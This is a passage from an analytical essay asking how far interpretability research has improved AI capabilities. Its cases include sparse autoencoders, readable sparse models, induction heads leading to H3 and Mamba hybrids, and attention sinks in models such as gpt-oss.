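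Researchers had usually reported a more favorable figure. They compared how much the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) rose when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activations with how much it rose when the activations were set to zero. By that measure, the autoencoder preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with zeros and 2.18 with the autoencoder (these numbers are invented). The autoencoder then scores 98.2%, yet developers might need ten times as much compute to lower a model's loss from 2.18 to 2.0.

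Ryan Greenblatt's standard for ambitious success was an explanation that performs as well as a model trained with 90% of the original compute. When an autoencoder replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer, GPT-4 performed as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Nobody had explained the weights before and after that layer, or checked what all 16 million of the autoencoder's features meant. Replacing the activations at every layer would presumably reduce performance further.

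Some of the loss may also come from the autoencoder's limitations. A larger or better one would reconstruct the activations more accurately and raise the figure above 10% without anyone understanding GPT-4 better. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy.

### Models trained to be readable

Another approach is to make the model readable from the start and see what the drawbacks are. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has so few connections that a person can follow them.

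The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as they could while it still gave the right answers. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same overall loss. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

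Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the earlier text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

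The sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as comparable ordinary models, even though they could do very little. Better software for sparse calculations could reduce that gap, but the OpenAI researchers thought such models were unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They hoped instead to build and study readable models as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 model. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists both problems as open.

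In July 2026, Mack, Tou and colleagues published a more efficient design in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. It builds something like a sparse autoencoder into every layer of the model. Before each layer that processes tokens separately, the activations pass through a bottleneck that keeps only a few features from a very large set. Storing such a set for every layer would take too much memory, so the model computes each feature's direction from its index number when needed. The layer can use only the features that get through the bottleneck, so this design avoids a common doubt about ordinary autoencoders, which is that they may find features the model does not use.

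Mack and colleagues estimate that at 1.3 billion parameters, their model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar ability. Their largest model was trained on 20 billion tokens, and the dense model matched its loss after 3 billion. The rest of the difference presumably comes from extra compute per token.

The two designs make different parts of a model readable, so the fall from at least 100 times to about 10 in eight months is not a like-for-like measure of how fast the gap is closing. The weight-sparse models have readable connections, so a person can sometimes follow a whole calculation. Mack and colleagues make the features readable but leave ordinary layers between them, so someone could see what such a model represents at each stage without knowing how it got from one stage to the next.

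The smallest model produced the most encouraging results. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories. They let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer activate for any one token. To test whether the neurons were interpretable, they had another language model describe each of 100 neurons from texts that activated it, then use the description to predict which other texts would. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for random guessing.

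That dense model's layers were an eighth as wide. Korznikov and colleagues also estimated that going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. If this held for large models, readable neurons would be practical, but the estimate comes from a model that writes stories for small children, which is far from enough evidence that it does.

All these experiments measure how much efficiency is lost by making models readable, which is different from how much would be lost by designing them from principles. The researchers chose a constraint, and ordinary training still found the algorithms. A designer would not have to accept that constraint, and could build one useful lesson from a weight-sparse model into a dense model without the hundredfold loss of efficiency. But a designer who had to specify the algorithms would face a much harder job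 than these researchers did.

### How much researchers can explain

Another way to measure the lag is by how often researchers can explain a model's outputs, rather than by compute. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, produced particular outputs, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features activated which others as the model produced its answer. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

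The graphs describe a stand-in for the model. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion paper on the method, describes how the researchers train a more readable component to imitate the layers that process tokens separately. Where the imitation is wrong, they add correction terms that nobody can interpret. They copy the attention patterns from the original model, so a graph can show what an attention head passed on from a token but not why the head attended to it. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

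"About a quarter" is also a rough judgement about prompts the researchers chose themselves. Harder prompts might have given a tenth, and easier ones a half. Nobody can convert the figure into compute either, because explaining a quarter of the prompts does not let you build a model that answers a quarter of them.

Induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier text, allow a more exact test. They are among the best-known mechanisms in language models, and researchers have used a method called causal scrubbing to check how much of their effect the usual explanation covers in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. The researchers replace every part of the computation that is unimportant according to the explanation with what the model would have computed on an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the predictions should hardly get worse.

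On tokens where copying from earlier text tends to help, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. With an unrelated text fed to the induction heads, the loss rose to 0.213. An explanation that leaves the model with loss *L* therefore recovers

$$\frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

of the heads' contribution. The standard account, much like the one Olsson and colleagues gave, recovered 35%. It makes separate claims about how the heads form their queries, keys and values. Tested alone, the claim about queries recovered 51%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about values 90%. Their errors accumulated when the researchers tested all three together.

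The researchers then added that heads in the first layer also pass on information about the current token, which raised the figure to 62%. Adding that the induction heads match the last three tokens instead of one raised it to 76%. Letting several first-layer heads run untouched brought it to 91%, but weakened the claims about what those heads do. A more specific version recovered 86%. In their summary, the researchers report 89% for a reasonably specific explanation, but they don't call it fully understandable to people.

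Explaining one mechanism took that much work, even in a model far smaller than any that people use. But the incomplete explanation still helped Fu and colleagues design their component. A designer needs to know which ability matters and roughly how a model achieves it, and can leave the details to training. Low coverage, though a serious obstacle to checking a whole model, is therefore a much smaller obstacle to finding a design idea.

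### Where current methods got their gains

The gap also depends on how fast training at scale improves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews estimates of how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Its best estimate is a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. These estimates rest on sparse data, and different methods give very different answers.

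*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to attribute the gains in training efficiency up to 2023 to particular changes. The researchers removed modern components from a small transformer, measured how much more compute it then needed, and compared transformers with the older LSTM at several sizes. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, their results account for an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold.

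| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The first two gains depend heavily on scale. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. The figure of 352 comes from extending that trend far beyond the largest models tested, which had 29 million parameters, so it could be badly wrong. However, the two largest changes still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in trend by 25% either way. An earlier estimate put the total gain at 22,000 times, and nobody knows how much of the difference is real progress that the experiments missed.

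The paper does not sort these changes by how people found them. But the two largest, the transformer and DeepMind's better balance between model size and data, drew on an understanding of hardware and training, which is roughly the kind of knowledge Steven Byrnes thought would do most for capabilities. Neither drew on an understanding of what individual models compute. Researchers kept most of the smaller changes because they scored well in trials.

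Better positional encodings, which Potts credits to interpretability, are among those smaller changes and gave only a modest gain in the experiments. This result may understate their value, because measuring training efficiency on short texts would not capture the benefit for very long inputs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains depended on scale, but suggests that developers may have looked for and found ideas that work best with a lot of compute because they were buying a lot of it. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other improvements, and some of those might come from studying models closely.

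The experiments behind the table left out the effect of better training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better designs and training settings made it 3.7 times as efficient.

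Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer material. They also think many design changes shouldn't be judged by efficiency, because their main value was letting developers train much larger models without the training breaking down. But their result suggests that a lot of recent progress did not come from clever architecture or theory. Newer collections of text are larger, and their makers filter them more carefully through trial and error, for example by training a classifier to pick out text that improves a model's scores.

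This affects how quickly the gap can close. Patel and Han found that the gains from data and from design were mostly independent, so a better collection of text helped old and new designs alike. People who build readable models can use the same text as everyone else, and if it helps their designs too, that progress doesn't change the gap. Principled design would then have to outpace only the remaining gains in current methods, even if their total gain is a full order of magnitude each year.

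Only design advances that cannot be applied to readable models would widen the gap. In Patel and Han's experiments, all design advances together came to 24% a year, or about a tenth of an order of magnitude, and some of those can be applied to readable models too. Mack and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs with Muon, a recent method for adjusting weights that other researchers developed. Nobody has tested whether this independence extends to readable architectures, and the advances that matter most at large scale may not show up in small experiments. Still, the yearly efficiency figures probably exaggerate how fast principled design must improve to keep up.

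### What became of neural architecture search

Neural architecture search, the competitor that Olah named, has done less than he had reason to expect. In 2019 it was producing some of the best image classifiers. But researchers had begun to compare it with random search, which picks designs at random from the same set of possibilities, trains them in the same way and keeps the best. Random search often did nearly as well. Much of the success therefore came from the engineers' decisions about which designs to include and how to train them, and less from the search program.

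Automated search has contributed a little to today's language models. The modern transformer in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses SwiGLU, a component based on a simple function called Swish. Google researchers found Swish with an automated search in 2017, although other people had already proposed the same function by hand. But people came up with the basic design of today's language models, and they also proposed most of the later changes and tested them one at a time.

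*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points to a reason why architecture search is difficult for large models. A search program needs many trials, so each trial has to be small. But if the most valuable designs show their advantage only at scale, small trials will rank them wrongly. A design could do worse than its rivals in every small trial and still do better in a model that costs a hundred million dollars to train. In principle, understanding could help, because someone who knew why a design should improve with scale would have a reason to try it despite poor results in small trials. Interpretability research has not yet provided such a reason for a frontier model.

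Olah was right that current methods would be hard to beat, but not for the reason he thought. Their strength comes from larger budgets, better data and a great many experiments run by people. AI agents that carry out research may revive automated search, especially for data. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data look like things an automated researcher could simply test.

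### Where the gap is narrowest

Nobody has yet designed a whole, competitive language model mainly from an understanding of what such models compute. In models far below the frontier, making just the features readable takes about ten times as much compute, and making whole circuits readable takes 100 to 1,000 times as much. These figures are not estimates of what a hand-designed model would need, but designing one would require much more knowledge than any of these experiments produced. Olah's second premise, that principled design is far behind, has held up well since 2019.

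It holds less well for single components such as the one Fu and colleagues designed, where the question is whether the improvement persists in larger models.

The gap may be narrowest after the main training, when developers correct particular faults. At that stage, methods based on understanding the network are sometimes cheaper than the alternatives. Prasad and colleagues used probes to provide rewards, at about a hundredth of what they estimated a stronger model with web search would cost. That figure excludes the labelled data needed to train the probes. A developer who wants fewer hallucinations only needs to find a signal in the network that is cheaper to use than the alternative, and can do so without explaining the whole network.

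Data could become the most important of these areas. If better data has driven as much progress as Patel and Han's results suggest, a tool that shows what a set of examples will teach a model would compete with current methods in the area where they gain the most. Goodfire's predictions from preference data are an early, small-scale attempt at this. Choosing pretraining text means sorting trillions of tokens, and the tool would have to outperform a simple classifier that already works and takes very little compute.

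## From image visualisations and induction heads to new architectures

Researchers have credited interpretability with improving several single components, where the gap between principled design and trial and error is narrow. A citation shows that they had read the interpretability work, but not that they needed it. Three tests help to tell the difference:

1. Origin: did the idea come from studying the internals of a trained model?
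2. Counterfactual: would somebody probably have found it soon anyway?
3. Survival: did the gain last in large, widely used models?

The counterfactual test is the hardest to apply because nobody can rerun history. The best evidence is usually whether another group had the same idea without looking inside a model.

### The early layers of AlexNet

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and nobody could say why it worked so well. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see which patterns each part of such a network responds to. They ran the network on a photograph, kept one activation, set the others in that layer to zero, and passed the result backwards through the layers to produce an image showing what had caused the activation.

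Zeiler and Fergus found two faults in AlexNet's early layers. The first layer slides small filters across the picture, and these had learned either very fine or very coarse detail, with little in between. The second layer contained false patterns, like the shimmer of a striped shirt on television, because the first layer's filters moved four pixels at a time and sampled the picture too coarsely. They shrank those filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time.

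The standard error rate is the share of pictures whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. It fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5% in the new version. A combination of six such networks reached 14.8% on the test set, the best published result at the time.

Visualisation was not the only reason for the lower error rate. The new version also restored connections that AlexNet lacked because its designers had split it between two graphics cards. Halving the step also means that each filter is applied at four times as many positions, so the network does more calculation. Widening the middle layers, an ordinary experiment, lowered the error further, to 16.0%.

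The case clearly passes the origin test but probably fails the counterfactual one. Anyone tuning an image classifier would vary filter size and step, and entrants in the 2013 competition soon beat the result. The change lasted for a while. InceptionV1 and ResNet, two of the most popular image classifiers of the next few years, both begin with 7-by-7 filters that move two pixels at a time. Their designers may have copied the setting or found it by trial and error.

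### Checkerboards in generated images

In 2019, Olah's best candidate for a case of interpretability improving capabilities was a fix to image generators that he had worked on himself. Generated pictures often had a faint checkerboard pattern, most visible in strong colours. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced the pattern to deconvolution, an operation that turns a small grid of numbers into a larger one.

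Deconvolution spreads each number in the small grid over a block of the larger grid and adds the values where blocks overlap. A one-dimensional example of the problem this causes has four equal inputs and a filter three places wide, with every weight equal to 1. Each block starts two places after the previous one.

| Place in the output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
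| From input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | | | |
| From input 2 | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| From input 3 | | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| From input 4 | | | | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The output is striped even though the input was plain. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, so some pixels get four times as many contributions as others.

Training could in principle correct this by learning the filter 1, 2, 1 instead of 1, 1, 1, which would make every total 2 except those at the two ends. But a real network has many filters that would all have to be balanced this way, and training rarely balances them completely. A filter four places wide would overlap evenly, since four is divisible by the step of two, but networks with even overlap still often learned filters that caused similar patterns.

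The fix is to enlarge the grid and filter it in separate steps, which deconvolution combines. The network first enlarges the grid by repeating each number, so that 1 1 1 1 becomes eight 1s, and then slides an ordinary filter along it one place at a time. Every output away from the edges is now a sum of three numbers. When Odena and colleagues made this change, the checkerboards disappeared.

They also found the patterns in networks with random weights, before any training. This is good evidence about the cause, but it weakens the case for crediting interpretability with the discovery. Someone could find the fault by thinking about the arithmetic of one layer, without studying anything a network had learned. Byrnes distinguished this kind of knowledge, which is about an architecture, from an understanding of a trained model.

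The case is also weak because others might well have found the repair without interpretability research. A student project had noted the uneven overlap in 2014, and researchers who sharpened low-resolution pictures already used similar resizing. The repair has lasted, though. Stable Diffusion, a very widely used image generator released in 2022, enlarges its grids by repeating numbers and then filtering them. If this was the best candidate in 2019, Olah had good reason to think that interpretability was not yet speeding up capabilities.

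### How induction heads work

Induction heads led to more ambitious changes. Take the sequence "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs". A transformer with induction heads raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next, in three steps:

1. In an early layer, one attention head moves information from each token to the next. The vector for "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the final "Mrs". This query matches the key of any token that has "Mrs" before it, so nearly all the attention goes to "Dursley".
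3. The head copies the value of "Dursley" to the end of the sequence, which raises the probability of that token.

An induction head needs at least two layers of attention, because a head computes each key from a single token's vector. Without the earlier head, the vector for "Dursley" contains nothing about the token before it.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads form suddenly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the models become much better at using earlier text. The researchers measured this by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there, which means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times (*e*⁰·⁴) the probability at the 500th token that it gives at the 50th. Some predictions got worse. In the opening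 of *Harry Potter*, models became less able to predict "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had already followed "Mrs" twice.

Two things that happen at once need not be cause and effect, so the researchers changed the architecture. They mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it, in a proportion *s* that the model learned:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

This gives a single layer the information that the earlier head would have supplied. One-layer models had never learned to make much use of earlier text, but with this change they did, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models destroyed almost all of their ability to use earlier text.

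The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had not removed heads from their largest models, and they described their evidence there as correlational. Designers of new architectures could still use the finding despite this weaker evidence.

### From induction heads to H3

In 2022 the main candidates to replace attention included state space models. A state space model keeps a list of numbers of fixed length, the state *x*, and updates it with each new token *u* to produce an output *y*:

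$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

The computation needed to process a text grows almost in proportion to its length, instead of with the square of its length. But *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* were the same for every token, so the model stored each token by the same rule whether or not it would matter later. The model also had no direct way to compare two tokens.

These models did well on audio but worse than transformers on text. To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two small tasks related to induction heads. In the first, a special marker appears in a string of random tokens and again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed the marker the first time. In the second, associative recall, the model has to remember several pairs. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", it should answer "2".

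They then designed a layer, H3, that could do both. It multiplies three signals, *Q*, *K* and *V*, which are computed from each token much like queries, keys and values:

$$\text{output} = Q \odot \text{memory}\big(\text{shift}(K) \odot V\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and "shift" and "memory" are two state space models. In the example, when the model reaches "2", the shift supplies the previous token, "a". Multiplication then stores "2" in the part of the memory reserved for whatever follows "a". Multiplying the contents of the memory by the final "a" leaves only "2". This closely resembles an induction head, which also uses the previous token and then looks for a match.

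The table compares H3 with two earlier state space models, S4D and GSS, and with attention. The last two columns give the perplexity of models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text.

| Type of layer | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
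| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | (all layers use attention) |

On its own, H3 nearly matched the transformer, a large improvement on earlier state space models. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the transformer by one point, and people worried about capabilities focused most on that result. But the GSS hybrid also beat the transformer and was only 0.2 points behind the H3 hybrid, even though GSS alone had scored little better than chance (5%) on the marker task. So most of the H3 hybrid's gain came from mixing two kinds of layer, and a layer designed around induction heads adds very little once a model has two attention layers to do the recalling.

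At 2.7 billion parameters, the H3 hybrid also outperformed a transformer of the same size that another group had trained, with a perplexity of 5.4 against 5.7 on a large text collection. At 1.3 billion parameters, it generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. To train models of this size, Fu and colleagues relied on a faster way to run state space models on graphics cards, which did not come from interpretability research.

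H3's designers confirmed that the work on induction heads had inspired them, but the evidence that they needed it is weaker. Associative recall came from a 2016 paper on a different kind of memory, and the multiplications came from linear attention, an approximation to attention that needs less compute and predates the study of induction heads. A group without the interpretability work could have noticed that state space models were bad at recall and tried the same ideas.

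### Hyena and Mamba

One successor to H3, Hyena, came out in February 2023. It alternated long filters with multiplications, and its designers reported that it matched a transformer with 20% less training compute on texts of about 2,000 tokens. In their acknowledgements, which *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes, they wrote that the work would not have been possible without "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". They cited Olsson and colleagues, along with research on how small networks learn arithmetic.

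Mamba followed in December 2023. Its designers made the rule for updating the state depend on the current token, so the model can store one token and ignore the next. This addresses the weakness of the fixed rule more directly than H3 did. On a version of the induction task, a Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens still gave the right answer on sequences of a million. The designers reported that Mamba, at around 3 billion parameters, did as well as transformers twice its size.

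The comparison depends a lot on which transformer is used. By one estimate from the published training curves, Mamba was as efficient to train as a transformer with up-to-date settings, twice as efficient as H3, and five times as efficient as either Hyena or a transformer trained like GPT-3. Hyena had therefore matched an old recipe for transformers, and ordinary improvements to that recipe had made transformers much more efficient to train than Hyena.

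Lawrence Chan had doubted that H3 mattered, but he took Mamba more seriously. In *LawrenceC's Shortform*, he called this line of work the strongest argument that mechanistic interpretability has had concrete effects on capabilities. He noted that the Mamba paper, like the earlier papers, cited interpretability as an inspiration for working out what state space models could not do and how to fix it. But he doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, because people had studied models on toy tasks long before, and Mamba's designers used neither Olsson and colleagues' measure of induction nor their repeated random text.

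Chan put this in terms of the Shapley value, a way to divide credit for a joint result. It takes every order in which the contributors could have joined, notes who made the result possible in each, and averages. Suppose that a design like H3 needed the habit of testing models on toy tasks, plus a reason to test recall. Either the work on induction heads or the 2016 paper could have provided that reason. With three contributors there are six possible orders:

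| Who makes the result possible | Number of orders | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Toy tasks | 4 | 67% |
| Induction heads | 1 | 17% |
| The 2016 paper | 1 | 17% |

Induction heads make the difference only when the toy tasks are already there and the 2016 paper is not. This account greatly simplifies the history, and interpretability's share would be larger if nobody had been likely to connect the older recall task with state space models. But it shows how interpretability could have inspired a design and still deserve a small share of the credit.

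Part of H3 also has a precedent in automated search, which found a similar component without anyone explaining an induction head. In 2021, before H3, Google researchers used a search program to improve the transformer, and called the result Primer. One of the two main changes was a filter over three neighbouring tokens, applied to the queries, keys and values. The similar component in H3 is its shift, and Mamba uses a descendant of that shift, a short filter over the last four tokens.

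### Hybrid models in 2026

Pure state space models have a limitation that better update rules cannot remove. A state that holds *b* bits can reproduce at most

$$\frac{b}{\log_2 V}$$

random tokens from a vocabulary of *V*. With 50,000 possible tokens, each takes 15.6 bits, so a state of a million bits could hold about 64,000 of them if the model used it perfectly and for nothing else. Attention has no such limit, because it keeps the keys and values of every earlier token. That makes a mixture attractive, with cheap layers for most of the work and a few attention layers for exact recall.

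Hyena's developers pursued this idea in StripedHyena. In their experiments, a model with attention in a quarter of its layers and Hyena in the rest needed half as much training compute as a pure transformer and a quarter as much as a pure Hyena model. Hessian.AI reports in *Architectures for longer sequences and efficient inference* that the 7-billion-parameter version beat Llama 2 13B, a transformer with nearly twice as many parameters, on a standard set of tests. Hessian.AI helped develop the model, so this is not an independent assessment.

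Large companies have since adopted hybrids, mainly because they are cheaper to run. If only one layer in four uses full attention, the model stores about a quarter as many keys and values for a long text. IBM's Granite 4.0, released in 2025, includes models with nine Mamba layers for every attention layer, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models also combine Mamba and attention layers. Alibaba used a form of linear attention in three quarters of the layers of Qwen3-Next in 2025, and kept the design for Qwen3.5 in 2026.

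In January 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax released a large hybrid model that used linear attention in seven of every eight layers. It went back to full attention for its next generation because its researchers had found that the hybrid did worse on difficult multi-step reasoning. Hybrids are still widely used among open models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the most capable models use them.

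The work on induction heads most clearly influenced models with Mamba layers, which descend from H3, although researchers had been developing state space models since 2020. Qwen's layers come from another line of research. Their central rule corrects what the memory holds for a key instead of just adding to it. Researchers proposed this rule for linear attention in early 2021, before anyone had published on induction heads, and they too tested it on recall. Without the work on induction heads, researchers would very probably still have developed hybrids by now, though perhaps some months later and with a different mix of layers.

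Interpretability may have contributed more through tests for new architectures than through any particular layer. Architecture designers have since assembled sets of small tasks, including recall, memorisation and compression, that draw on research into how language models work. A candidate design takes only minutes to train on these tasks. The designers discard the candidates that do badly, then check whether higher scores among the rest correlate with lower perplexity in larger models.

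This is the narrowed search that a commenter had warned Olah about in 2019. It could also help with a problem that held back automated search, that small trials rank designs wrongly. But the published check used training runs of about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a fifteen-thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. It is some evidence that the tests predict performance in small models, but very little evidence that they do so in frontier models.

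### Who was right about H3

H3 caused an argument among safety researchers soon after it appeared. Chan later recalled that concern about it on Twitter was one reason he and Hobbhahn wrote their post on publishing interpretability research. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* resumed the argument in 2023. Its writer did not expect H3 or Hyena to bring powerful AI much closer, and thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. But the example showed that understanding models better could lead to more capable ones, so the writer gave more weight to the case against publishing.

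Chan replied that such advances had not lasted at scale, but this did not reassure another commenter. They wrote that interpretability had improved alignment just as rarely, and that far more papers had tried to use it for capabilities. They blamed exploratory research, which they said turns up whatever is easiest to find, mostly things that are useful for capabilities. They recommended studying models' values instead.

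Someone else objected that if there are very few ways to align a powerful model, finding one that works could be worth far more than finding one more way to improve capabilities.

Three years later, H3 and Hyena have almost disappeared, as Chan would have predicted. But the family of architectures they belong to has lasted much better than either he or the case study predicted, and companies now train models with tens of billions of parameters that contain Mamba layers. Chan was closer to right about how much of this depended on interpretability. The H3 hybrid barely beat one with a layer that could not do the induction task, and other researchers had reached several of the same ideas by other routes. The case study was right about the more modest claim that the link is real, since three successive groups read an explanation of how transformers recall earlier text and used it to improve a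 competing design.

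## Attention sinks and the changes they prompted in language models

An attention sink is a largely irrelevant token, often the first, that receives much of a head's attention. Several widely used models, including OpenAI's open models and DeepSeek-V4, now contain changes that deal with attention sinks. Among findings about the inside of language models, this one perhaps has the strongest claim to have changed the models people use. The claim holds only if the finding led to those changes rather than explaining them afterwards.

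### Why a head needs a sink

Softmax is the formula that makes a head's shares of attention add up to one, even when no earlier text is relevant. For example, an induction head finds no match if the current token has not appeared before, but it must still assign all of its attention. If it spreads that attention evenly, it adds a mixture of irrelevant tokens to the model's calculation.

A text of four tokens shows the problem and two solutions.

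| Scores | First token | Each of the other three | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| First token 5, others 0 | 98% | 0.7% | 100% |
| All 0, with *e*⁵ added to the denominator | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.6% |

A score of 5 gives the first token a weight of *e*⁵, or about 148, compared with 1 for each of the others. If training has also made that token's value close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the head's output is then what it would have been without the first token, multiplied by the share of attention that went to the other tokens, here 2%.

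Adding *e*⁵ to the denominator has nearly the same effect, and no token has to serve as the sink.

### How researchers found sinks

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to help chatbots handle day-long conversations. Developers can save memory by keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens. But when the researchers kept only those of the last 1,024 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book, compared with 5.40 when they kept those of the first four tokens and the last 1,020.

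To find out why, they averaged the attention patterns of a smaller Llama model over 256 short sentences. Beyond the bottom two layers, the heads attended heavily to the first token. To test whether the meaning of the opening words mattered, the researchers replaced them with four line breaks. Perplexity rose only to 5.60. They concluded that the position mattered and that softmax was the cause. All later tokens can attend to the first one, so training can easily turn it into a sink. Deleting it then removes most of the softmax denominator. In the example above, the three irrelevant tokens would jump from 0.7% of the attention to 33% each.

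Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens along with the recent text. It ran stably over four million tokens and was up to 22 times as fast as recomputing the recent text for every new token. It did not improve the model's memory, since the model still lost the text in between.

In 2023, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues found the same behaviour while studying quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Extreme values make this difficult. If 8 bits, or 256 levels, must cover the range from −1,053 to 1,053, the levels are about 8 apart and most ordinary values round to zero. The researchers traced the extreme values to heads that training had pushed towards doing nothing, and added a gate that let the heads do nothing directly. Findings of this kind led Evan Miller to propose "off-by-one" softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator.

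Timothée Darcet and colleagues found something similar in vision transformers, which treat patches of a picture as tokens. Some patches of plain background had unusually large activations. Probes showed that these patches held little information about their own part of the picture and more about the picture as a whole, so the model was apparently reusing them as storage. The researchers added a few blank tokens, called registers, for this purpose, and the large activations in the background patches disappeared.

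*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) connected sinks with massive activations, the few extreme entries in the first token's vector that can be thousands of times as large as the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how these entries give attention heads a fixed target. The model rescales every vector before each layer, so a few huge entries shrink the others in the same vector to almost nothing, and the result is nearly the same whatever the text. When the 2024 researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head, most of the attention went to those instead, and the massive activations did not form.

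### A learned term in the softmax

Xiao and colleagues had already tested two ways of providing a sink on purpose. They trained three models with 160 million parameters: an ordinary one, one with Miller's softmax, and one with an extra learnable token at the start of every text. The extra token worked, giving a perplexity of 18.01 with only that token and the recent text in memory, and scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. The model with Miller's softmax still relied on the opening tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 without them and 18.01 with four of them.

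An extra 1 in the softmax denominator may be too small. If 1,000 irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0, together they still get 99.9% of the attention, unless the head learns to lower all its scores.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, in which each head *h* learns the size of the extra term for itself:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

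Here *s* is a score and *b* is the learned number. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the term to off-by-one attention and attention sinks, citing Miller and Xiao et al., and says it lets a head attend to no tokens. The description does not measure the benefit. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) later said that gpt-oss reported better training stability, but OpenAI's account of the architecture does not mention this.

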